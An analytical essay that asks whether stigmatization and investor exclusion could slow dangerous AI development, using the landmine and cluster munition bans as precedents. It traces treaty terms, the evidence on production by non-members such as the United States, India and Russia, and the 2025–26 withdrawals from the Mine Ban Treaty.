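# Can stigmatization and investor exclusion slow the development of dangerous AI capabilities?

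## How are stigmatization and investor exclusion supposed to stop something from being made?

Stigmatization and investor exclusion both put pressure on the makers of a harmful product. Stigmatization is a deliberate effort to make producing or using something shameful, so that those who do it lose standing, partners, customers or staff. Investor exclusion is a policy of not owning, lending to or underwriting certain companies (underwriting means guaranteeing the sale of a company's new shares or bonds). Selling existing holdings is called divesting. Neither tool requires the consent of the producer's government. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions used both partly for that reason, since several of the largest military powers refused to sign the treaties banning those weapons.

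AI presents a similar difficulty. The main frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are in the United States and China, which both stayed outside the two weapons bans. No treaty forbids these companies from building dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or AI research without human direction. People who want to delay such capabilities, but doubt that governments will agree on a ban soon, have therefore asked whether stigmatization and investor exclusion could help.

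The weapons campaigns are a precedent for AI only if production of the weapons fell, stigma or investor exclusion caused the fall, and the same cause would affect AI companies. Someone could accept that production fell and still doubt that the campaigns contributed much.

### What the two treaties prohibit

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997 and opened it for signature in Ottawa that December. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years, clear its mined land within ten, and back the ban with criminal penalties at home. The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Mines designed for vehicles remain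 legal, even if they have a device that sets them off when someone tampers with them.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) copied most of this structure. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to explode and stay dangerous. The convention covers weapons whose submunitions each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can pick out a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A manufacturer can therefore comply by redesigning its weapon, and the count of banned weapons would then fall even though the factory stayed open.

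Article 21 of the cluster munition convention, which has no counterpart in the Mine Ban Treaty, obliges members to promote the convention's norms and to make their "best efforts" to discourage states outside it from using the weapon. The disarmament group Article 36 quotes a later commitment by the members to condemn documented use "by any actor" and to reinforce norms that stigmatize cluster munitions. So stigmatizing outsiders is official policy under this convention, and governments share the task with campaigners. But Article 21 also lets members fight alongside an ally that uses cluster munitions.

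Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, bringing it to 162 members, and the treaty took effect there on 1 November (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). The treaty had 166 members before Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow in early 2026 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine is still a member but has declared the treaty suspended for itself, which the other members reject because the treaty has no provision for suspension.

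A background note from the secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists 112 parties and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Only Lithuania has withdrawn, in March 2025. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran are not parties to either treaty, and India and both Koreas are among the states that are not parties to the cluster munition convention. States have no legal duties under a treaty to which they are not parties.

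### How a norm spreads, and how it might reach a state that refused it

Political scientists call a shared standard of proper conduct a norm. In the best-known account of how norms spread, published in 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, committed advocates try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong, often by renaming or dramatizing it. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other states then join quickly, even where no domestic movement demands it, because they want to look legitimate, conform, and think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, and professional training, bureaucratic routine and habit keep it in place.

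Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, though some states count for more than others. A country that neither makes nor uses mines adds little by renouncing them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban may have helped set off the cascade. About 60 states backed the ban by May 1997, and 122 signed it in December.

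The account acknowledges that it has no theory of why a norm tips or how to predict when one will, and it stresses that many never do. Norms also spread at very different speeds. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach its first twenty countries, then spread to some forty-eight more in two decades. The mine ban went from a declaration by sympathetic governments in October 1996 to a signed treaty in fourteen months. A campaign against a fast-moving technology would need a norm to spread as quickly as the mine ban did, and the theory can't predict whether it will.

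Researchers also disagree about how much of this was due to shame. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the early phase of both weapons bans and found that governments joined because they wanted to be seen as leaders and because campaigners praised them for it. In Petrova's view, opposition from the United States, Russia and China even helped the bans gain support. If Petrova is right, the number of signatories is weak evidence that stigma works on unwilling governments, since many signed for the credit.

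A ban may influence even a state that never agreed to it. Its leaders may care about their standing abroad, partly because their own citizens judge them by it. Its allies, if they have joined the ban, cannot help it make the weapon. Its companies may borrow, sell and recruit in countries where the ban is law. Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), argues that treaties create social pressure on members and non-members alike, and that the mine ban changed the behavior of major military powers, including the United States. In a review of the book, Andrea Birdsall reports a more guarded version of this claim, that non-members have to engage with expectations they officially reject, but some look for alternative legal arrangements with looser conditions on the use of mines.

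Finnemore and Sikkink noted that American officials showed the same need to engage when they kept explaining why they still needed landmines in Korea. People don't make excuses for a practice that nobody condemns, so the excuses are a sign that the norm exists, but not that production has stopped. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately measured the strength of a norm separately from changes in conduct, since otherwise the claim that norms change conduct would be true by definition.

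### Five channels from pressure to producer

Stigma can close a factory only by changing something for the people who run it. This could happen in five main ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The most direct channel is a loss of orders. Armies buy nearly all mines and cluster munitions, and states that join the treaties banning them can no longer buy them at all. A state outside the treaties may also stop buying because its officials expect criticism or its allies object. If this channel were at work, the weapon would disappear from defense budgets before its production line closed, and the army's need for it would stay about the same, since a drop in need would also explain the missing orders. The channel can also work in reverse, with one large customer bringing a product back. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making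 them, but the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026), the alliance of groups behind the cluster munition ban, reported that Israel had resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

Export licences are a second point of control. An arms maker generally needs its own government's permission to sell abroad, and a government can refuse without joining any treaty. In May 2016 the White House blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, according to a *Foreign Policy* report that Petrova cites. If refusing licences stopped production, there would be a record of refusals or a standing moratorium, and producers that depended on foreign buyers would quit before those that supplied their own army. Another check is whether refused customers bought elsewhere. That would be displacement, meaning that a restrained activity moves to another company, country or owner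 instead of ending.

Investor exclusion is meant to raise a company's cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer investors and lenders to obtain money. If enough of them refuse, those who remain can ask for more, and some loans may not be available at any price. The company might then cancel projects that are no longer profitable. More plausibly, if the condemned product brings in a small part of its revenue, the board might drop it to regain access to the investors who had excluded the company. If exclusion works in these ways, the company's borrowing costs should rise above those of similar companies when the exclusions begin, and companies whose shareholders and banks were most inclined to exclude them should stop making the product earlier than others.

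Campaigners believe they have seen this happen. *Divestment as humanitarian disarmament*, an undated leaflet from Stop Explosive Investments, lists Textron, Lockheed Martin, Orbital ATK and Singapore Technologies Engineering as producers from states outside the convention that stopped production and cited pressure from financial institutions. This is an interested party's account of the companies' stated reasons. It deserves some weight, but a board that has lost its orders may have its own motives for crediting investors. The number of investors who sold doesn't show whether divestment stopped production either, because someone bought every share they sold. The leaflet also presents divestment as a way "to spread the stigma against the weapons" to states outside the ban. On that view, an exclusion list could hurt a company by damaging its reputation, even if its borrowing costs didn't change.

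Stigma may also lead engineers to resign or turn down jobs, and customers for a company's other products to go elsewhere. Evidence of the effect on staff would be resignations that name the product, vacancies that stay open longer in the condemned division than in the rest of the company, and higher pay for the same work. This pressure is particularly likely to move production instead of stopping it, since a company can sell the division to a new owner who runs the same machines with the same workers. Tests of the effect should therefore count production lines as well as companies.

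Pressure can also lead to new laws. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions note, 67 members have national legislation to implement the ban, and 12 of these also prohibit investment in the weapons. A production ban in a member state cannot close a factory in a country outside the treaty, but an investment ban can put pressure on that factory through its shareholders and lenders. If the investment bans caused divestment, financial institutions in those 12 countries would drop producers around the date of the law, while institutions in other member states would keep their holdings longer. Even then, shame may have contributed by helping the laws pass, although a bank that sells because the law requires it is not itself responding to shame.

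### Why a fall in production is not enough

If production falls after a campaign begins, the campaign may have caused the fall, but so may other things. Armies may have had full warehouses, found a better weapon, or lost the enemy they were preparing for, and producers may have been leaving a poor business anyway. Comparing states that joined a ban with states that didn't does not remove the problem, because the states that join are likely to be those that needed the weapon least. To measure the campaign's effect, we need to know what production would have been without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so it has to be estimated from a comparison.

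Vehicle mines offer one, since the Mine Ban Treaty leaves them legal and many of the same armies buy them. Take invented numbers. Ten countries make antipersonnel mines before a campaign and four afterwards, a fall of six. Over the same years the number making vehicle mines falls from ten to seven. If both would have followed the same path without the campaign, then three of the six exits would have happened anyway:

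effect of the campaign = (4 − 10) − (7 − 10) = −3

The estimate of the campaign's effect depends on the assumption that antipersonnel and vehicle mines would have followed the same path without the campaign. It is too low if some of the stigma spread to vehicle mines, and too high if producers switched from antipersonnel to vehicle mines, since that would inflate the vehicle mine figures used for comparison.

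Comparing companies that made the same weapon also helps. A researcher could ask whether companies excluded by many investors stopped making it before companies excluded by few, or whether exits cluster around new laws, lost contracts or published exclusion lists. Internal company documents would be better evidence than press statements. No single kind of evidence would be conclusive, but the five channels should produce different patterns, and agreement among several kinds of evidence would be hard to attribute to chance.

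Military threat can strongly affect whether states produce mines. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to begin producing them after leaving the treaty. The threat from Russia had grown, even though the campaign against mines continued. If greater danger can restart production, the calmer years after the Cold War may have helped to end it, and a campaign that succeeded in those years would look more powerful than it was.

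### What a frontier AI developer needs to keep going

A frontier AI developer depends on money, chips, electric power, staff, customers and permission. It has to pay for a training run (the long computation that produces a model) before it has anything to sell, with money that can come from shareholders, lenders, a parent company or a government. The chips are specialized, a small number of firms make them, and governments can restrict their export. The data centers that house them need a large and steady supply of electricity. Staff who have trained the largest models are scarce, and they can leave for a competitor. Permission covers building sites, grid connections, chip exports and, in some places, the sale of the model itself. Each of these dependencies might be affected through one of the five channels. The orders channel is the least like the weapons case, because armies were nearly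 the only buyers of mines, whereas AI is dual-use (it has both civilian and harmful or military uses) and most of its customers are buying help with ordinary work.

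## Did the landmine ban cut production in countries that never joined it?

Far fewer countries make antipersonnel mines today than in the early 1990s, but most of those that stopped also joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so they show that a ban can work on governments that accept it. AI campaigners would need evidence about governments that refuse, and there is little of it. The United States stopped making mines without joining the treaty, and a few smaller producers say they did too. But eleven of the states that the Monitor, the research arm of the campaign against landmines, listed as producers in 1999 were still on its list in 2025.

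### How the campaign got its treaty

Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some of them fitted artificial limbs or cleared minefields in countries such as Cambodia. From that experience, they argued that a weapon that any passer-by can set off decades after a war ends should be illegal, whatever its military use.

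Governments first took up the issue in a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any large producer could block a ban. In May 1996 the members agreed only on restrictions, such as requiring all antipersonnel mines to be detectable and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct after a time.

Canada then moved the talks to a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa in October 1996, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, a right to withdraw in wartime, and a definition that would exclude the antipersonnel mines it packed with antitank mines. The other governments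 refused, and the United States did not sign. These governments had accepted a treaty without the largest military powers in order to keep it free of exceptions, and the campaign hoped that stigma would influence the countries that stayed out.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price describes how campaigners built that stigma. They publicized injuries that armies had treated as a minor side effect of war. They also tied the new norm to older ones, above all the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians and the revulsion against chemical weapons. Price particularly emphasizes a change in the burden of proof. Before the campaign, critics had to show that mines did unacceptable harm. By the mid-1990s, governments had to explain publicly why they still needed mines, and many had no good answer ready.

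### What the count of producers measures

More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 12, all outside the treaty, that still "develop, produce, or acquire" them. Only four seem to be making or developing mines now: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The other eight (Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam) have no known active production, but the Monitor lists them because they have not ruled out future production.

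A country can therefore be on the list only because its government has not promised to refrain from making mines. Singapore's main arms maker, Singapore Technologies Engineering, announced in 2015 that it had left the antipersonnel mine and cluster munition business, but Singapore is still listed because its government has made no such commitment. The United States came off the list when it promised not to make mines, went back on when it withdrew the promise, and came off again when it renewed it, all without any change in what its factories were doing. The number of countries on the list follows declared policy at least as closely as production.

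Human Rights Watch (2024) cites the drop in production, along with "the virtual end to transfers", as evidence of the treaty's positive impact. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, so it is judging its own work. The drop is real, but most of it came early and in countries that joined. The first edition of *Landmine Monitor*, published in spring 1999 shortly after the treaty took effect, reported that the number of producers had already fallen from 54 to 16. In 2025 there were still 12, so little has changed since then among the states outside the treaty.

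| Position on the Monitor's list | States |
|---|---|
| Listed in 1999, later joined the treaty | Iraq, Turkey, Yugoslavia |
| Listed in 1999, not in 2025, never joined | Egypt, United States |
| Listed in both years | China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Vietnam |
| Listed only in 2025 | Armenia |

Thirteen of the 16 producers listed in 1999 never joined the treaty, and two of those 13, Egypt and the United States, have since left the list. Egypt says it stopped making mines in 1988, four years before the campaign began, so the campaign is unlikely to be the reason. Israel stopped in the 1990s and was not on the 1999 list. That leaves the United States as the only large producer on the 1999 list that never joined and no longer makes mines.

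The figure of four active producers may well reflect a real decline in places such as Singapore, but the older lists did not count active production lines, so we cannot measure the change. The 2025 list also could not include Finland, Lithuania and Poland, because it came out before they had left the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published with the next edition of *Landmine Monitor* on 24 November 2026, lists new production, acquisition and use among the causes of at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

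Exports changed more than production did. During the 1990s China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States announced limits on exporting antipersonnel mines, though none of them accepted the treaty. Some of these limits were narrow. Russia's covered only mines that were hard to detect or did not self-destruct. Still, the open trade in mines nearly disappeared. This is the best evidence that the norm influenced states that had rejected it, but giving up exports cost them little. A simple mine cost $3 to $30, so a government that gave up the sale of a million mines lost $3 million to $30 million. An export ban also does little to limit production for a country's own army. The trade has not entirely ended either, since the Monitor found Iran advertising antipersonnel mines for export in the year before its 2025 report.

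### The United States, which stopped but never joined

Congress banned the export of antipersonnel mines in October 1992, the same month the six organizations founded their campaign. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans sponsored the measure, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation had lobbied for it. The people who later ran the international campaign therefore helped pass the American law, but the law could not have resulted from a treaty or a worldwide stigma, because neither existed yet.

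The United States made its last antipersonnel mines in 1997, the year of the treaty. At that point President Clinton had refused to sign but said that the country would look for alternatives and might join in 2006 if it found them. Each of the next five administrations changed the policy:

- In 2004 the Bush administration dropped the goal of joining and decided to keep mines that destroy themselves, with no end date.
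- In 2014 the Obama administration promised not to produce or acquire any more antipersonnel mines, and not to use them outside the Korean peninsula.
- In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled those limits and let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere.
- In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the limits, again with an exception for Korea.
- In December 2025 the second Trump administration lifted the ban on use once more.

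Production did not follow these changes. From 2004 to 2014, and again from 2020 to 2022, official policy permitted new antipersonnel mines, but the government ordered none. The 2014 promise came seventeen years after the last mine left the factory. Abramson adds that American forces used antipersonnel mines only once in this period, in Afghanistan in 2002. Bower's argument that treaties also put pressure on non-members relies heavily on this kind of conduct. A state that rejects the treaty but barely uses its legal freedom for decades appears to be under social pressure.

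But it also looks like the behavior of a state that already had enough mines. The Pentagon said in 2014 that it had about three million antipersonnel mines, which would start to deteriorate in about ten years and be useless in about twenty. That was more than 25 times the roughly 118,000 mines of all types that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War, the last time they laid mines on a large scale. With so many mines and so little use for them, the military had no reason to buy more, even if no one had condemned the weapon.

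One purchase does point to the norm's influence. In the 2000s the Army developed Spider, a set of networked munitions that a soldier monitors and fires by remote control, to stop infantry from crossing a piece of ground, as a mine would. The early design included a switch that would have let a victim set off the munitions, which would have made them antipersonnel mines under the treaty. Human Rights Watch campaigned against the switch, members of Congress demanded a review, and the Army fielded Spider without it. The Army accepted a more complicated and expensive weapon that the treaty allowed, and a full stockpile of mines doesn't explain that choice. This is evidence that condemnation affected the design of a weapon in a country outside the treaty, though it did not make the Army give up the task.

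The export ban had lasted 32 years when the Biden administration, responding to an urgent request, announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobby in Washington, points out in a brief it has since updated that the transfers went against both the ban and Biden's own 2022 policy. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia was now leading its attacks with infantry on foot instead of armored vehicles, and that Ukraine was already making its own mines, which would be more dangerous to civilians than American ones that switch themselves off. FCNL replies that self-destruct mechanisms often fail. Austin's defense fits Price's account in one respect, since an official of a state outside the treaty felt obliged to justify the transfer on humanitarian grounds, but the US still sent the mines.

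### The campaign against American component makers

The campaign also targeted companies. In *Exposing the Source*, an April 1997 report, Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had worked on antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. Most made electronics, plastics, explosives or metal parts rather than assembling mines, and some said they had not known where the parts ended up. Human Rights Watch wrote to each company asking it to renounce any future role in making antipersonnel mines, and published the answers.

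Seventeen of the 47 (36 percent) agreed, among them Motorola and Hughes Aircraft. Others refused, including General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems, the leading contractor for American mines. Alliant objected that it was wrong to link its products, which were designed to self-destruct, with the mines that injured civilians in poor countries.

The answers fit the companies' incentives. Motorola sold phones and chips to the public, earned almost nothing from mines, and had a brand to protect, so it lost very little by renouncing them. Alliant sold weapons to the government and had much less to gain from public approval. If this is right, stigma works best on suppliers for whom the condemned product is a sideline, and least well on the specialists needed to make it.

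However, these pledges alone can't have stopped American production. Alliant made no pledge, but it also stopped making antipersonnel mines because the government stopped ordering them. The pledges might have mattered if the Army had wanted to restart production in 2004 or 2020 and some suppliers had refused to sell to it. The Army never tried, so nobody knows whether companies would have kept their pledges or how quickly other suppliers would have taken the work.

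*Exposing the Source* may have had an indirect effect by bringing the names of well-known companies into the political debate while Clinton was deciding whether to sign, and by making mines more awkward for the Pentagon to buy. This is plausible, but any such effect is hard to separate from that of other events in 1997, including the visit of Diana, Princess of Wales, to a minefield in Angola in January and the award of the Nobel Peace Prize to the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, in October.

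### India and Russia, which kept producing

India faced much the same condemnation. It has stopped exporting antipersonnel mines, sends observers to the treaty's meetings, and says it supports eliminating the mines eventually. But it also says it needs them to defend long borders until there is an alternative. During a military standoff with Pakistan in 2001 and 2002, the Indian army laid mines along much of the border. In August 2022 India's defense minister handed over the first Nipun mines, a new antipersonnel type that a state laboratory had designed with Indian companies. The press reported that India planned to buy about 700,000.

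So India resembles the United States in what it says and exports, but differs considerably in what it makes. The most obvious difference between the two countries is that India has fought several wars with neighbors across land that infantry can cross, while the United States has had no such neighbor. The one place where the United States insisted on keeping mines was Korea, where its ally has one. South Korea faces the North Korean army across a mined frontier, and it is also among the four active producers. Ownership may also matter. State laboratories and factories have supplied most Indian mines, so foreign customers and shareholders had less to object to.

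A large stockpile evidently doesn't stop a country from producing mines if its army wants a better one and its government doesn't care much about criticism. Russia inherited an enormous Soviet stockpile and still reported 26.5 million antipersonnel mines in 2004, but it developed a new one anyway, the POM-3, which senses approaching footsteps and jumps into the air before exploding. Human Rights Watch identified the POM-3 in Ukraine in March 2022. According to the Monitor, Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively there since its invasion.

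### Other reasons to stop making mines

The producers that stopped may have had reasons unrelated to the ban. One possibility is that mines had so little military value that armies hardly needed them. A study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross and published in 1996 looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided any of them. That same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, signed an open letter telling President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

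Yet serving commanders did not agree that mines had little military value. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban, and Finland stayed out of the treaty for more than a decade because its army relied on mines. Armies had also been buying mines for fifty years without concluding that they were useless. Price argues that campaigners made the military value of mines an open question by recruiting retired officers and asking for evidence. In this account, low military value and stigma are not entirely separate causes. The campaign made it possible to say in public that mines were not worth keeping. It probably could not have done so with a weapon that officers regarded as essential, and no comparable campaign has ended the production of artillery shells, which also kill many civilians.

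Substitutes explain part of the change. Besides vehicle mines, the treaty permits Claymore mines, which throw steel balls in one direction, as long as a soldier sets them off. Armies with money could also buy sensors, drones and more accurate artillery to cover ground they would once have mined. Rich producers could therefore give up mines more easily than poor ones, which may be one reason why nearly all of Western Europe stopped production while Myanmar and North Korea did not. Spider was also a substitute, but the Army shaped it to fit the ban, so substitutes made compliance easier but were not always the reason for it.

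Production began to fall before the treaty existed. Italy, one of the largest exporters, halted its exports in 1994, and Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. Most of the fall in the number of producers had happened by the time the treaty took effect. This timing counts against the treaty as a cause, but not against the campaign, which had been running for more than six years by then. The fall also overlapped with the end of the Cold War, when European armies shrank, budgets fell, and the forces that the minefields were meant to stop withdrew. Other weapons don't provide a clean comparison, because the same armies were buying less of nearly everything.

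George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may only show that a treaty is undemanding. The landmine record fits that criticism well, because most states that faced a hostile army across a land border stayed out of the ban, while most that joined had no such threat. Bower's case that the ban influenced outsiders depends on showing that at least some of them gave up something they wanted. That seems right for exports and for Spider, possible but unproven for American production, and wrong for production in India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

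Lesley Wexler (2003), a legal scholar, describes non-members' partial measures as "second-best responses" to shaming. A government under pressure may stop exporting mines, pay for mine clearance, or switch to self-destructing mines in the hope of ending the criticism. The United States did all three and was for many years the largest donor to mine clearance. These steps saved lives, but they also let the government answer its critics while keeping three million mines and the right to make more.

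My best reading of the evidence would put the campaign's effect on American production somewhere above zero and well below the whole.

### Five countries leave

No country had left the treaty until December 2025, when the three Baltic states completed their withdrawals. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five countries border Russia. The Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls their withdrawals "a historic first".

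Three of the five, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, also intend to produce mines. Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that the two countries want mines for themselves and for Ukraine, and it quotes no humanitarian doubts from officials. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that by October 2026 Finland was moving to restart domestic production and planned to make a million mines. That is about as many as Finland destroyed after it joined the treaty in 2012. Poland's army has been consulting manufacturers about contracts for millions of mines, and Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* names Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, as one that wants the work. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) also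 describes Finnish and Polish plans for millions of mines.

Belma's open interest is a change from 1997, when Motorola wanted its name off a list of companies connected with mines. But Belma is a military supplier, so it resembles Alliant more than Motorola. It also belongs to Poland's state-owned arms group, so it has no private shareholders who might be persuaded to sell.

Campaigners have responded much as they did in the 1990s. After Poland said it might make mines and lay them along its borders, the Ottawa Convention's president, the Zambian diplomat Eunice Tembo Luambia, issued a statement (*Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*). In October 2026 an organization opposed to the Finnish and Polish purchases wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers, according to *Painostuskampanja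 yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula 2026). *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton 2026) warns of civilian casualties and wider damage to humanitarian protections. Neither government had dropped its plans by late November.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six-month withdrawal period ends stays bound until the war is over. It tried to suspend the treaty instead. The Monitor reports growing signs that Ukraine used antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, and social media posts suggesting that Ukrainian companies and individuals make them. If those reports are correct, production has restarted in a country that is still legally bound not to produce mines. Ukraine had never fully complied with the treaty, since it missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile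 and still has mines left.

### A weak norm, or a conditional one?

These withdrawals could mean that the norm was always weak but untested, or that it was fairly strong but held only while governments thought they could do without the weapon. If it had always been weak, some members should have left earlier, for convenience or to save money, and the departures should not have been concentrated in one place. Instead, no member left for 26 years, and then five left within three months, all of them bordering a country that had invaded its neighbor.

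*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study of Finland by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), supports the second reading. It examines what had made the ban possible for Finland and what brought the mines back. Its main explanation is that the war in Ukraine changed Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics. It also lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. A different government in Helsinki or Washington might therefore have led to a different decision.

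The Polish and Baltic defense ministers said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank. According to a reply carried by ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the harm to civilians will far outweigh "any marginal military advantages". Campaigners won this argument in the 1990s, when each side used nearly the same words. Their case persuades fewer people in countries that have watched minefields slow both armies in Ukraine for several years.

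Norway is the best evidence that the threat from Russia does not alone determine whether a country leaves the treaty. It too borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty and criticized Finland's decision to leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that if members weaken their commitment, the stigma will weaken for everyone. However, Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometers long, against more than 1,300 for Finland, so staying is less risky for Norway. Norway also hosted the negotiations in 1997, and its reputation is tied to the treaty. Of the five countries that left, Estonia and Latvia have not announced plans to manufacture mines, while the other three have.

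The remaining members still create some difficulties for those that left. FOI expects trouble for cooperation between Finland and Sweden, because their forces work closely together and Sweden interprets the treaty strictly. Swedish troops are not allowed to help lay Finnish mines, and the allies will have to work out who may do what in a shared defense plan. Supporters of the treaty had hoped for this kind of pressure through allies, but here it has only complicated Finland's decision to leave, not prevented it.

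On balance, the second reading fits better. The norm held where armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but it lost much of its force in several countries when their governments decided they needed them. Even a norm that fails under threat can delay a return to production, because closed factories and destroyed stocks take time to replace. Finland's government announced in April 2025 that it would leave the treaty. A year and a half later it was still preparing to restart production, because it had to give six months' notice and had neither a stockpile nor a working production line.

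## Did the cluster munition ban cut production in countries that never joined it?

Argentina is the only country outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions that has clearly given up making the weapon. The other seventeen countries that stopped all joined. The United States is a more useful case for judging the campaign against cluster munitions, because it never joined or promised to stop, yet bought no new ones for eighteen years. Army documents from 2008 and 2009 show that political pressure was part of the reason. The pause ended in September 2025, when the Pentagon ordered new cluster shells from Israel.

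### Who stopped and who did not

At least 35 states have together developed or produced more than 200 types of cluster munitions since the Second World War, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Eighteen of them had stopped by 2025. The 2026 edition lists eighteen others that still produce the weapon or reserve the right to. It added Ukraine because newly examined evidence suggests that it tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

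| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Stopped and joined the convention | Australia, Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Chile, Croatia, France, Germany, Iraq, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Stopped but never joined | Argentina |
| Outside, with evidence of new production in the 2026 edition | China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia, South Korea |
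| Outside, without such evidence, but still reserving the right to produce | Brazil, Egypt, Greece, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore, Türkiye, Ukraine, United States |

Nobody has confirmed a case of a member producing cluster munitions since the convention took effect in 2010. But the clear split in the table is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it seems, because a country can't both produce the weapon and comply with the convention. The Monitor also uses the same listing rule as for mines, so countries nearly always leave its list of producers by joining. Several members had stopped production before they joined. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom never reported closing or converting a factory, most likely because they no longer had one in use. As with landmines, the countries that joined were often those that could stop most easily.

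The states outside the convention are a better test, and their recent record is poor. In 2025, seven of them (Greece, Israel, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Türkiye and the United States) indicated that they were not producing cluster munitions, though none had promised not to start again. A year later, the Cluster Munition Coalition reported new production in Israel, Poland and Romania, and signs that the United States planned to resume production. So a country outside the treaty can stop production for years and then restart without breaking any commitment.

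The number of countries with evidence of new production rose from four in the 2025 edition to nine in 2026, but production may not have risen by nearly as much. The count depends heavily on what governments disclose and what is found on battlefields. The 2025 edition said India and Pakistan might also be producing cluster munitions, but both were too secretive for researchers to tell. Iran was counted in 2025 but not in 2026, although it repeatedly fired cluster munitions at Israel in 2026.

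### Why the United States stopped buying

In April 2008 a State Department official said that cluster munitions made up as much as half of the artillery and rocket support for some Army and Marine units, and that US forces could not fight without at least the option of using them. On 30 May, governments meeting in Dublin without the United States agreed on the text of the ban. On 19 June the Pentagon adopted its own policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), the main rule was that any cluster munition US forces used after 2018 had to leave less than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded, and no commander could waive the limit.

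That rule ended the Army's ongoing purchases of one version of the Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System (GMLRS), a satellite-guided artillery rocket. That version carried about 400 small grenades. O'Boyle (2008), in *Project Office has Precise Procurement Needs*, quotes the program's manager, Colonel David Rice, as saying that the Army would stop buying it after receiving the rockets already in progress, in line with the new policy.

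Rice was more candid the following March in slides for an association of weapons specialists. *Precision Fires Rocket and Missile Systems* (Rice, 2009) describes the cluster rocket as in full production "yet no longer deemed politically suitable". It warns that from 2019 the Army would have no efficient way to hit targets that were spread out or whose position it knew only roughly. It also mentions a purchase by the United Arab Emirates, so there was still at least one foreign customer.

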